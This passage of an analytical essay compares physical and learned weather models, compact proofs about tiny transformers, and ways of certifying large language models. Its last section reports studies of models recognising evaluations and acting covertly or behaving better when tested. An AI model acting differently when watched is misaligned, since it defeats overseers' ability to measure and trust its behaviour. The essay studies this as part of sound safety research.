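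Developers train most learned models on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The model takes in the state of the whole atmosphere and predicts it six or twelve hours later, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the record. For a longer forecast, the model uses each prediction as its next input. The forecast takes minutes on one graphics processor. But learned models still depend on physical models, because ECMWF produced ERA5 by correcting a physical model with observations, and most learned models also get their starting values from a physical system.

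Kitcher's demand for stringency counts against calling a network unified just because one set of numbers covers all the world's weather. Training a network on past data is a method that fits almost any subject. It does not require the network to treat strong storms by the same rule as weak ones, so only experiments can show whether the network does.

### Accuracy in ordinary weather

ECMWF (2025) put its own learned model, the AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025 and reported that it beat the best physical models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent. A learned ensemble with 51 members followed in July. The physical model was also improving. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that the physical ensemble's errors in temperature and wind near the ground fell by 10 per cent.

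A more detailed comparison comes from Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They tested two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physical ensemble. The forecasts were of the temperature two metres above the ground, over land, in 2022. One of their measures was the continuous ranked probability score, which one can write as

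score = average distance of the members from the observed value − ½ × average distance between members

A lower score is better, and for a single forecast the score is the size of the error. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 25 per cent better than the physical ensemble and GenCast 17 per cent better. Both scored better than the physical ensemble at every lead time from 12 hours to five days.

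Most weather services correct a physical ensemble statistically before they use it. Wessel and colleagues applied a common correction, which replaces the ensemble's mean m and variance s² in each grid cell with

new mean = a + b × m + a seasonal adjustment
new variance = γ + δ × s²

The correction, with constants fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, improved the physical ensemble's score by 14 per cent. That left WeatherNext 2 about 13 per cent ahead of the corrected ensemble and GenCast less than 4 per cent ahead. Adding a few fitted constants to the physical model therefore provides much of the learned models' advantage in ordinary weather.

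Philosophers had not expected learned models to do this well. Northcott (2019), in *Big data and prediction*, examined four subjects, including the weather, and concluded that big-data methods had improved predictions little or not at all and had limited prospects. *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (2017) used weather forecasting to argue that more data can make predictions worse and that prediction depends on a theoretical context. Northcott's prediction of limited prospects has proved wrong for the weather. The claim about theoretical context has held up better, because the networks learned from data that a physical model had helped to produce.

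### Record heat, cold and wind

Average scores barely reflect how well models forecast record-breaking weather, because it is so rare. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues therefore built a test from records alone in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first circulated in 2025). For every grid cell on land outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that went beyond these limits. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

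Across 244,450 grid cells and two forecast times a day, about one case in 1,100 was a heat record. Even if a model's squared errors were ten times as large for heat records as for other weather, its overall mean squared error would be less than 1 per cent higher.

Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. On all the data for 2020, the learned models predicted wind better than HRES, and GraphCast and Fuxi also predicted temperature better at most lead times. But on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as though their forecasts had a soft upper limit.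 HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less.

Selecting cases by their outcome can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. But the evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells. The records are also local, so a temperature that is new for Siberia in February may be common elsewhere. A network that could apply what it learned in one place to another would not necessarily be predicting conditions outside its training data.

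### Single forecasts and ensembles

Wessel and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair. Developers trained GraphCast to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose a city has a one in five chance of reaching 42 degrees and will otherwise reach 37. The mean is 38, so a model that forecasts the mean would miss the extreme even if it had the chances right. The developers of Pangu-Weather and Fuxi minimised absolute error instead, which favours the median. The median here is 37, so such a model would also miss the extreme. HRES is a single simulation of the atmosphere, so it can forecast 42.

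This helps explain why the learned models predicted too few records, but it does not fully explain GraphCast's larger errors. If the temperature turns out to be y, a single outcome drawn at random from the correct distribution has an expected squared error of

(mean − y)² + variance

On a day that reaches 42 degrees, the mean has a squared error of 16 and the random outcome has an expected squared error of 16 + 4 = 20. A forecast therefore won't be closer to the records than the mean just because it is a single simulation. Yet Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was much closer to them than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as its finer grid or a tendency to run hot, which would reduce its error in a test on observed heat records.

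Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the problem. Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same history. For heat, Wessel and colleagues found the opposite:

| | Improvement in predicting whether a record occurs, three days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | Share of records hotter than every member |
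|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The first column uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it is not. The physical ensemble predicted too few records because its members were too similar to one another. The statistical correction spread the members out. The corrected ensemble missed few records, partly because it predicted too many. An emergency planner who looked only at missed records would not notice the extra false alarms.

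The heat in London on 19 July 2022 is an example. Four and a half days ahead, all the models gave similar forecasts. By the last day and a half, the members of the physical ensemble had converged on temperatures that were all below the observed value. The learned ensembles, particularly GenCast, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near that value.

These results depend on which data are used as the record of what happened. Thermometers do not cover the globe, so researchers score forecasts against reconstructions such as ERA5. Wessel and colleagues mainly used a different one, the starting values of HRES, which gave 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 gave 622,799, and only 317,268 records appeared in both. Against ERA5, the learned ensembles' lead was inconsistent, and the physical ensemble predicted some records better. Both learned ensembles had received extra training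 on the HRES values, so they reproduced details over mountains that ERA5 smooths out.

Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. For record heat, the learned ensembles again did better than the physical one, by 7 to 19 per cent depending on the model and the time of day. But about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physical ensemble.

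This is good evidence that learned models can now predict record heat better than an uncorrected physical ensemble. It covers only one variable in one year, and it does not overturn the earlier result for cold and wind. ECMWF has since given its physical ensemble a finer grid.

### A model trained without strong cyclones

A record high temperature may be only slightly above the previous one. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, tested a larger step by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an earlier learned model. The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They deleted every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the samples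 and all or nearly all the cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-step scale.

As a control, they trained a second version without a random quarter of the samples but with all the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals in ERA5.

The control version and a version trained on all the data predicted these storms fairly well, but somewhat underestimated their strength. In the version trained without strong cyclones, predicted pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles an hour in a day, all its forecasts stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days. Yet it predicted global weather, weaker cyclones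 and the paths of the storms as well as the other versions did. Testing it only on these would not have revealed the problem, and its forecasts of Lee would have led people to prepare for a moderate storm.

Versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, did much better in that region. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without that ocean's strong cyclones predicted about as well as the one trained on all the data. The network could apply what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another. It could not learn about them from weak cyclones, or from the deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics, which form differently. In Myrvold's terms, it connected strong cyclones in different oceans but did not connect weak cyclones with strong ones.

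Sun and colleagues also checked a physical balance that holds in real cyclones above the layer of air near the ground:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

Here r is the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed around it, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g the acceleration of gravity and f a number that depends on the earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the push needed to keep the air turning. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts did not satisfy this balance even when the network had trained on every storm. That version still predicted strong storms fairly well, so the missing balance cannot fully explain why the other version failed.

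FourCastNet is older than the models forecasters now use. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer learned ensembles, whose training data included strong storms, on cyclones from 2025. WeatherNext 2, which the paper calls FGN, predicted the location better than the physical ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms, and GenCast did so for 78 per cent. Both also matched how wind and pressure vary together, once Chalumeau and colleagues had adjusted for differences in overall strength. But both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10 per cent. A learned model would therefore be more useful for deciding which coast to evacuate, but the physical ensemble gives a better idea of how strong buildings must be.

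### Why a law can hold where a fitted pattern fails

Sinking air, which contributes to many heatwaves, shows what a physical law offers. As air sinks, the pressure rises and compresses it. If it exchanges no heat with its surroundings, it warms for each metre of descent by

g / c = 9.8 / 1,005 ≈ 0.0098 degrees

where c is the heat in joules needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree. Air that sinks two kilometres therefore warms by nearly 20 degrees. Neither number comes from the local temperature record, so the formula works the same way on a day that breaks the record. This is explanatory depth rather than unification, since the relation holds when one town's weather changes to something new. It would be just as useful to that town if it applied to nothing else.

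A fitted pattern has no such support outside the range of its data. Many formulas can give the same results at every temperature between 10 and 35 degrees but different results at 45. The learned models of critical heat flux diverged in this way beyond the range of the measurements. Akaike's theorem doesn't support such extrapolation, because it concerns new data from the same conditions as the old.

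But a forecast can fail even when the physical laws behind it hold. The physical model's fitted numbers may be wrong in new conditions. For example, a value for evaporation that modellers tuned in normal summers may be too high in an unprecedented drought, and the forecast would then be too cool. The starting values may also be wrong, or the ensemble's range of forecasts may be too narrow. On 19 July, the physical ensemble missed the temperature in London even though the laws of motion held.

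Fitted patterns can extend to new events when the training data include something similar from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, perhaps because similar weather had occurred in other regions. Sun and colleagues cite work in which learned models responded realistically to small disturbances unlike anything in their training data. It is hard to know in advance which events will be similar enough. Zhang and colleagues also note that learned models predicted the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

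### What forecasting centres do

ECMWF runs its physical and learned models side by side and upgrades both. It also publishes scorecards that compare them and a list of known faults for each, which differ in kind. Magnusson, in slides for ECMWF, shows the learned ensemble predicting snow where there should have been none, and notes that fixing a learned model requires different methods from fixing a physical one.

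National weather services normally issue public warnings, and ECMWF's forecasts are only one of their inputs. According to Wessel and colleagues, these services correct the raw forecasts, combine them with those from other models and add the judgment of meteorologists, and some have begun to include learned models alongside physical ones.

Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes. If two forecasts have typical errors of the same size σ, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, their average has a typical error of

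σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the root-mean-square error by 13 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, but by less than 3 per cent if the correlation is 0.9. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned models tended to miss the same records, so averaging a learned model with a second one may reduce the error less than averaging it with a physical model would.

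Averaging can also hide an extreme. If a physical model forecasts 42 degrees and a learned one 38, the average of 40 will not trigger a warning set at 41. A service could instead issue a warning when either model gives a high enough probability, though this would produce more false alarms. The extra false alarms may be acceptable given how much a missed extreme can add to the expected loss.

Zhang and colleagues want governments to keep funding and running both kinds of model. Erich Fischer, a co-author, called their result a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly in Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. The newer results on heat weaken the claim that physical models are always better for extremes, but each kind of model still does better on some kinds of dangerous weather, which is a good reason to keep both.

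### Northcott's case for purely predictive models

Northcott defends relying on what he calls purely predictive models, which predict well without describing the causes at work. Many scientists prefer a theoretical model even when it predicts badly, because they hope it will at least explain something. Northcott replies that a model can explain an event only if it identifies real causes, and that scientists need empirical success to know whether it does. A theory without such success therefore provides neither prediction nor explanation. He concludes that purely predictive models are best when scientists cannot achieve empirical success in any other way.

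His examples show two conditions for using this method. Refining the theory must have failed to improve the predictions enough, and there must be enough data to test the alternatives. Weather forecasters can test each change on a huge archive, whereas people who predict American presidential elections from the economy have fewer than 20 usable elections. The method's drawbacks are that success in one setting does not easily carry over to another, and that modellers often cannot say which part of the model produced it.

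In 2017, Northcott used the physical weather model as his example of a purely predictive model, because modellers had chosen its extra terms by trial and error. That classification is too coarse for choosing between physical and learned models. Northcott allows that experiments elsewhere can support a causal claim, and such experiments strongly support the equations for moving air, though not the doubled mountain height. A physical model is therefore partly causal and partly predictive, while a learned model is much closer to purely predictive.

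Routine forecasts meet Northcott's conditions well. Forecasters can check a temperature forecast every day in thousands of places, and tomorrow's weather usually resembles weather in the archive. If a learned model has predicted better over many such checks, its lack of explanation is no reason to avoid it.

His argument requires empirical success at the task in question, so it does not favour either kind of model for extremes in general. On present evidence, it supports learned ensembles for record heat and cyclone locations, and physical models for peak winds in cyclones. Neither good average scores nor elegant equations of motion count as success at these tasks.

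Nobody can check predictions of an event far beyond any record beforehand, but a distinction from Northcott's later work can help. According to Clarke (2026), in *Robert Northcott’s Science for a Fragile World*, Northcott calls a relation stable if scientists can easily predict how it will differ from one case to another, and fragile if they cannot. The warming of sinking air is stable. The link that FourCastNet found between a weak cyclone's state and its later strength was fragile, since it failed for storms stronger than those in the training data. A forecaster who faces a cyclone stronger than any in the archive therefore has reason to give the physical model more weight when predicting the storm's strength, even if a learned model has better predicted the paths of recent storms.

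## Proving what a small neural network does: short explanations and weaker guarantees

The researchers who discovered FourCastNet's trouble with strong cyclones changed its training data and compared its forecasts with real storms, without examining the network's internal parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by what those parts do. If they succeed, one short explanation covers every input, including those nobody has tested. The disunified rival is a complete list of the network's answers, which is perfectly accurate but treats each input separately. For a very small network, researchers can produce both and measure how much accuracy the short explanation loses.

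### How a small network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were transformers, the design used in large language models, but each had only one layer and lacked several usual parts. On average, they were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible four-number sequences.

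The network gives each of the four numbers a weight, called attention, which is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 47, the 50 gets about 98 per cent of their combined weight, but only about 77 per cent if they are 50 and 49. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights, and its answer is the number with the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 per cent of random sequences.

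These two mechanisms explain nearly all of the network's answers to 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. The explanation leaves out some small effects, such as a slight influence of the numbers' order.

### From checking every sequence to a short proof

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that a network's accuracy, averaged over all input sequences, is at least some bound b. Each of their proofs combines a calculation on the network's parameters with a general argument that, for any parameters, the result never exceeds the true accuracy. Understanding the network helps researchers find a calculation that takes little compute and still gives a high bound. If they have misunderstood the network, the bound will still be true but too low to be useful.

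The most direct proof is to run the network on every possible sequence. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the input multiplies the count of sequences by 64, so inputs of ten numbers would give about 10¹⁸ sequences. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no calculation.

A proof that needs much less computation uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the sequence 10, 30, 50, 20, the largest number is 50. The 20 has a special role because the network reads its answer from the last position. The 10 and the 30 can pull the output away from 50, but their combined pull is an average of their separate pulls, so it can't be worse than the worse of the two. If the network is right on all the simpler sequences where only 10s or only 30s accompany the 50 and the final 20, it must also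 be right on this one.

Researchers therefore need to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. The number of these sequences scales with the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power, and it stays close to that for longer inputs. This cubic proof takes about 34 million operations and gives a bound of 95.3 per cent. It loses a few points because it counts a sequence as an error whenever the network fails on one of the simpler sequences, even if the network gets the original right.

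To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues considered two numbers at a time and assumed the worst about a third, instead of checking every combination of the three. This can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two effects that both depend on a number y. When y is small, the first effect is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. When y is large, the first is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The lead is always at least 9, but adding the worst value of each effect gives 0 − 1 = −1, which doesn't rule out an error.

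A researcher who knows that the second effect depends mostly on y can add its average for each y to the first effect. The first part is then always 10, and what remains of the second is never below −1, so the bound is 9 again. In the shortest proofs, this trick doubled the bound at almost no extra cost:

| | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
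| Cubic proof | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Shorter proof, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Shorter proof, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column measures how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the structure the proof relies on is correct. Checking sequences alone means recording 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or 1.1 billion numbers.

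The tradeoff between computation and accuracy varies a great deal. Moving from the full check to the cubic proof reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the computation by only a further factor of 16 and lowers the bound by another 25 points.

The bound also depended on how well the explanation fitted the particular network. Among the 151 networks, those that came closer to basing attention on size alone tended to get higher bounds from proofs of the same length. The relation was loose, accounting for only about 41 per cent of the variation even for the type of proof where it was clearest.

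### Why small errors add up

The short proofs give low bounds mainly because of the parts nobody has explained. To prove a bound without understanding a part, researchers must assume it does as much harm as it could. Each part may do little harm, but the assumed harms add up. A hundred independent errors of size 1, each as likely to be positive as negative, typically add up to about 10, but someone who doesn't know how they are related has to allow for 100.

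Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified the calculation of attention, which multiplies several tables of numbers together. In the product of these tables, the pattern that favours larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so ignoring the rest causes little error. But multiplying the tables out takes a lot of computation. When the researchers instead simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the possible error came out orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless.

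They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't line up. If so, the problem will get worse in deeper networks, where errors pass through many more steps. Reactor engineers avoid it by measuring how far off their predictions are and using the spread of those errors to set a limit, which gives them a high probability of safety rather than a proof.

### Other tasks and larger networks

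The 2024 networks were tiny, and Gross and colleagues acknowledged that their proofs had not revealed anything qualitatively new about the networks. Later researchers have used the method on harder tasks, where it has helped to settle a disagreement. Two teams had proposed incompatible mechanisms for how the same network combined the elements of a mathematical group, such as the different ways of rearranging a set of objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposed a third explanation and turned all three into proofs. The new explanation gave higher bounds from shorter proofs, which is a better reason to prefer it than how natural it seems.

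Another task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Earlier work described the method small networks seem to follow for this task but treated one of their layers as a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained how that layer does its part of the calculation and backed the explanation with a formal proof.

These are still small networks that do exact mathematics. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to larger ones is that people have written every proof by hand. The paper explores using a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's activity using features shared across several layers. It does not yet give a full proof for the part of the network that moves information between positions. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues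 (2026) prove narrower statements about how a transformer's attention behaves when one particular input changes slightly. These statements help check an explanation for that input, but they do not bound the network's overall performance.

### Estimates that compete with random testing

Random testing is hard to beat for estimating average accuracy. Someone who tried one of Gross's networks on 10,000 random sequences and found eight errors could be 95 per cent confident that its accuracy was above 99.85 per cent. None of the short proofs guarantees an accuracy close to that. Random testing is much weaker at finding rare failures, since one that occurs once in a billion inputs will almost certainly not appear among 10,000.

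The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the 2024 study, now works on this problem by giving up proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* imagines a network that causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold together. Each holds for one input in a million. If someone can see from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

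To estimate this by testing for catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ tests, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is derived from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Averaging a network's output over N random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network there is a mechanistic method that is at least as accurate in the same computing time, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read, because only an algorithm has to use it.

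In 2026 ARC confirmed part of this for networks with random internal numbers, which is how every network starts out before training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that tracks the approximate distribution of values from layer to layer without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than random testing could detect, with an error below 30 per cent. But the method relies on the numbers being random. The networks people use are trained, and ARC does not yet know how to extend the method to them.

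Even very small trained networks are hard to analyze. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of them, some trained to find the second-largest number in a list. For one with ten parameters and a list of two numbers, the researchers calculated from its structure that it should err about once in 13,000 cases, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand one with 32 parameters. In one with 432, they worked out what several parts do, including one that keeps track of the largest number so far, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy well. ARC would regard even matching random testing on that network as a major breakthrough.

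Mechanistic estimates also lack the protection of a proof. In the example of the three conditions, suppose one input in ten million triggers all of them through an unnoticed common cause. The true chance of catastrophe is then at least 10⁻⁷, or a hundred billion times the estimate. In an overview of ARC's research, one of its staff acknowledges that an estimate built on such assumptions can perform terribly. The hope is that whenever one fails, there is a structural reason that someone could find and add to the explanation. The staff member also writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this kind, so for now the approach is a research programme and does not justify relying on a network.

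### Grading explanations by their virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ask how researchers should choose between competing explanations of a network. To be considered at all, an explanation must refer to real parts of the network, trace the causes step by step and make predictions that could turn out wrong. They then compare explanations by a list of virtues collected from the philosophy of science, most of which they define mathematically. Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. Fruitfulness is the same for data that nobody had when they devised the explanation. For unification they use the quantity

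log [ probability of all the data together / product of the probabilities of each item alone ]

with both probabilities calculated on the assumption that the explanation is true, and averaged over the data that might have turned up. For two phenomena that both occur, the fraction is Myrvold's Dₕ. In his example, where each has a probability of 1/10 and the first makes the second certain, the fraction is then 10 and its logarithm is 3.32 bits. But nine times in ten neither phenomenon occurs, which brings Ayonrinde and Jaburi's average down to about 0.47 bits. Myrvold does not average in this way, and he subtracts whatever connection people would have expected anyway. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not subtract it, so their measure also gives an explanation credit for links that were already obvious.

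They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. An explanation is hard to vary if any small change to it lowers

log of accuracy − complexity

This has the same form as Akaike's score, but his theorem fixes the size of the penalty, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open how to measure complexity. Complexity could be the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it, and these measures can rank explanations differently.

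Compact proofs appeal to Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly because they make the choice between simplicity and accuracy concrete. The work needed to check the proof measures simplicity, and the height of the bound measures accuracy. A vague explanation, or one that leaves gaps between cause and effect, will usually give a useless bound. Other methods have looser standards. Some explain a network's activity with thousands of features, many of which may have little effect on its output, and others explain each task separately without checking whether the same parts serve several tasks. Jaburi has worked on compact proofs himself, but the reasons for favoring them seem sound for small networks. He and Ayonrinde say that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger ones.

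They urge researchers to look for more unified explanations, but unification is not among their reasons for favouring compact proofs. Unification helps a proof only indirectly, by saving work when one mechanism is used for millions of sequences. If the mechanism fits those sequences badly, the bound falls.

When virtues conflict, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for explanations on the Pareto frontier, where no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. The last proof in the table is not on the frontier, because the averaging trick gives twice the bound for the same work. The other three could all be on it, and the frontier does not help anyone choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi let that choice depend on the researcher's purpose, which is sensible but means their framework has no general rule for how much accuracy to give up for unity.

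They also claim that the virtues make an explanation more likely to be true, but their evidence for this is thinner. As an example of simplicity, they say that Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems could both fit the data and that we should prefer Copernicus's because it is simpler. But the version they describe has elliptical orbits, which Kepler introduced, and Kepler's tables were far more accurate than Ptolemy's, so someone choosing between those two would not have needed to consider simplicity.

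### How a proved bound differs from a prediction

The network is wrong about 0.08 per cent of the time whichever proof someone uses, so a bound of 70.2 per cent on its accuracy does not predict an error rate of 29.8 per cent. If a regulator required a proved accuracy of 90 per cent, the cubic proof would be enough and the shorter one would not, but that would not be evidence that the network was unsafe. Relying on the shorter proof might lead the regulator to reject a good network, which would be a real loss, but its simplicity would not lead her to approve a bad one. At Tacoma, by contrast, the deflection theory's omissions made a dangerous bridge look safe.

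This gives a cautious person a good reason to rely on a short explanation despite its lower accuracy, as long as it comes with a proof. The reason doesn't extend to most unified theories, because they offer no guarantee about the direction of their errors. It also doesn't apply when checking every case is feasible, as it is with four numbers, because the full check proves more. With ten numbers, the full check would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the network, so a proof that depends on what the inputs have in common may be the only practical kind.

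Even a high bound on accuracy may not rule out the most important errors. If 1 per cent of inputs are dangerous, a network with a proved accuracy of 95.3 per cent could still fail on all of them. Gross and colleagues' method can address this in principle, because one can replace accuracy with any score, including one that counts a dangerous error a thousand times as heavily, and can change how often each kind of input occurs. But someone has to define the score and the inputs exactly before proving anything about them. That is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, and much harder for the conversations that a company has to consider before it releases a large language model.

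## Certifying an AI model's behaviour: many separate tests or one account of its character

Researchers have written useful proofs about how networks that pick the largest of four numbers will behave, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model. A company therefore has to rely on weaker evidence to decide whether such a model is safe enough to release. The company, or an outside auditor, may want to know whether the model would help someone build a weapon, give false reports of its own work or take actions its user never authorised.

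Most of the evidence comes from separate tests, each measuring one kind of behaviour. Companies publish many of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. The tests form a patchwork, like the reactor engineers' correlations, because a good result for one behaviour may be no guide to another. The unified alternative is an account of the model's character. If training has given a model the character of an honest and careful assistant, that single fact would explain many test results and allow predictions about untested situations.

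### What 10,000 clean trials establish

If a model fails with probability p in each use, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

Ten thousand trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.03 per cent. That may be good enough for one person who uses the model occasionally, but over a billion uses it still allows as many as 300,000 failures. To show that there would be fewer than 30, testers would need 100 million trials without a failure.

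The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but testers often write a few scenarios and then vary the names and wording. If 10,000 prompts consist of 100 versions of each of 100 scenarios, and the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the testers have only 100 independent trials. The limit is then about 3 per cent.

It also assumes that the model's use will resemble the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 per cent of conversations that contain an unusual cue, and never without it. If the cue occurs in one conversation in 50,000, then 10,000 conversations drawn at random have only a 6 per cent chance of revealing a failure. If a business later used the model for work in which every request contained the cue, the failure rate would be 30 per cent. Reactor engineers also set limits from test data, but operators can keep a reactor within the tested range. A company can block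 some requests to a general-purpose model, but it can't keep every conversation close to one it has tested.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on these failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This is a sensible way to extend a set of separate tests, but each new test covers a failure that somebody has already seen.

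### Models that recognise tests

Even a test that closely resembles real use can mislead if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

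Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes including a remark such as "This appears to be a test." Researchers can also find signs of recognition in a model's internal activity, so a model that never mentions a test may still recognise it and treat it differently.

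If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary uses, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of

0.2 × 1% = 0.2%

Running ten times as many tests would measure the 0.2 per cent more precisely but would not bring it closer to 1 per cent. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero no matter how many tests there were.

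The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether a model recognises a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress remarks about tests. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios that tempted it to. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers of several freely available models. It also cites an experiment in which the same kind of change altered how often a model acted covertly. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so a company can't take a correction factor from another company's model.

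System cards typically report how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested, as counted by another model. This rate is a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found very few such remarks in its own tests, but noted that models may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

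If a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested, a failure suggests that the problem is at least as common in ordinary use. Testers therefore generally have better grounds for rejecting a model that fails than for approving one that passes. However, a model might act recklessly in an obviously artificial scenario but not in a real one.

### From insecure code to a change of character

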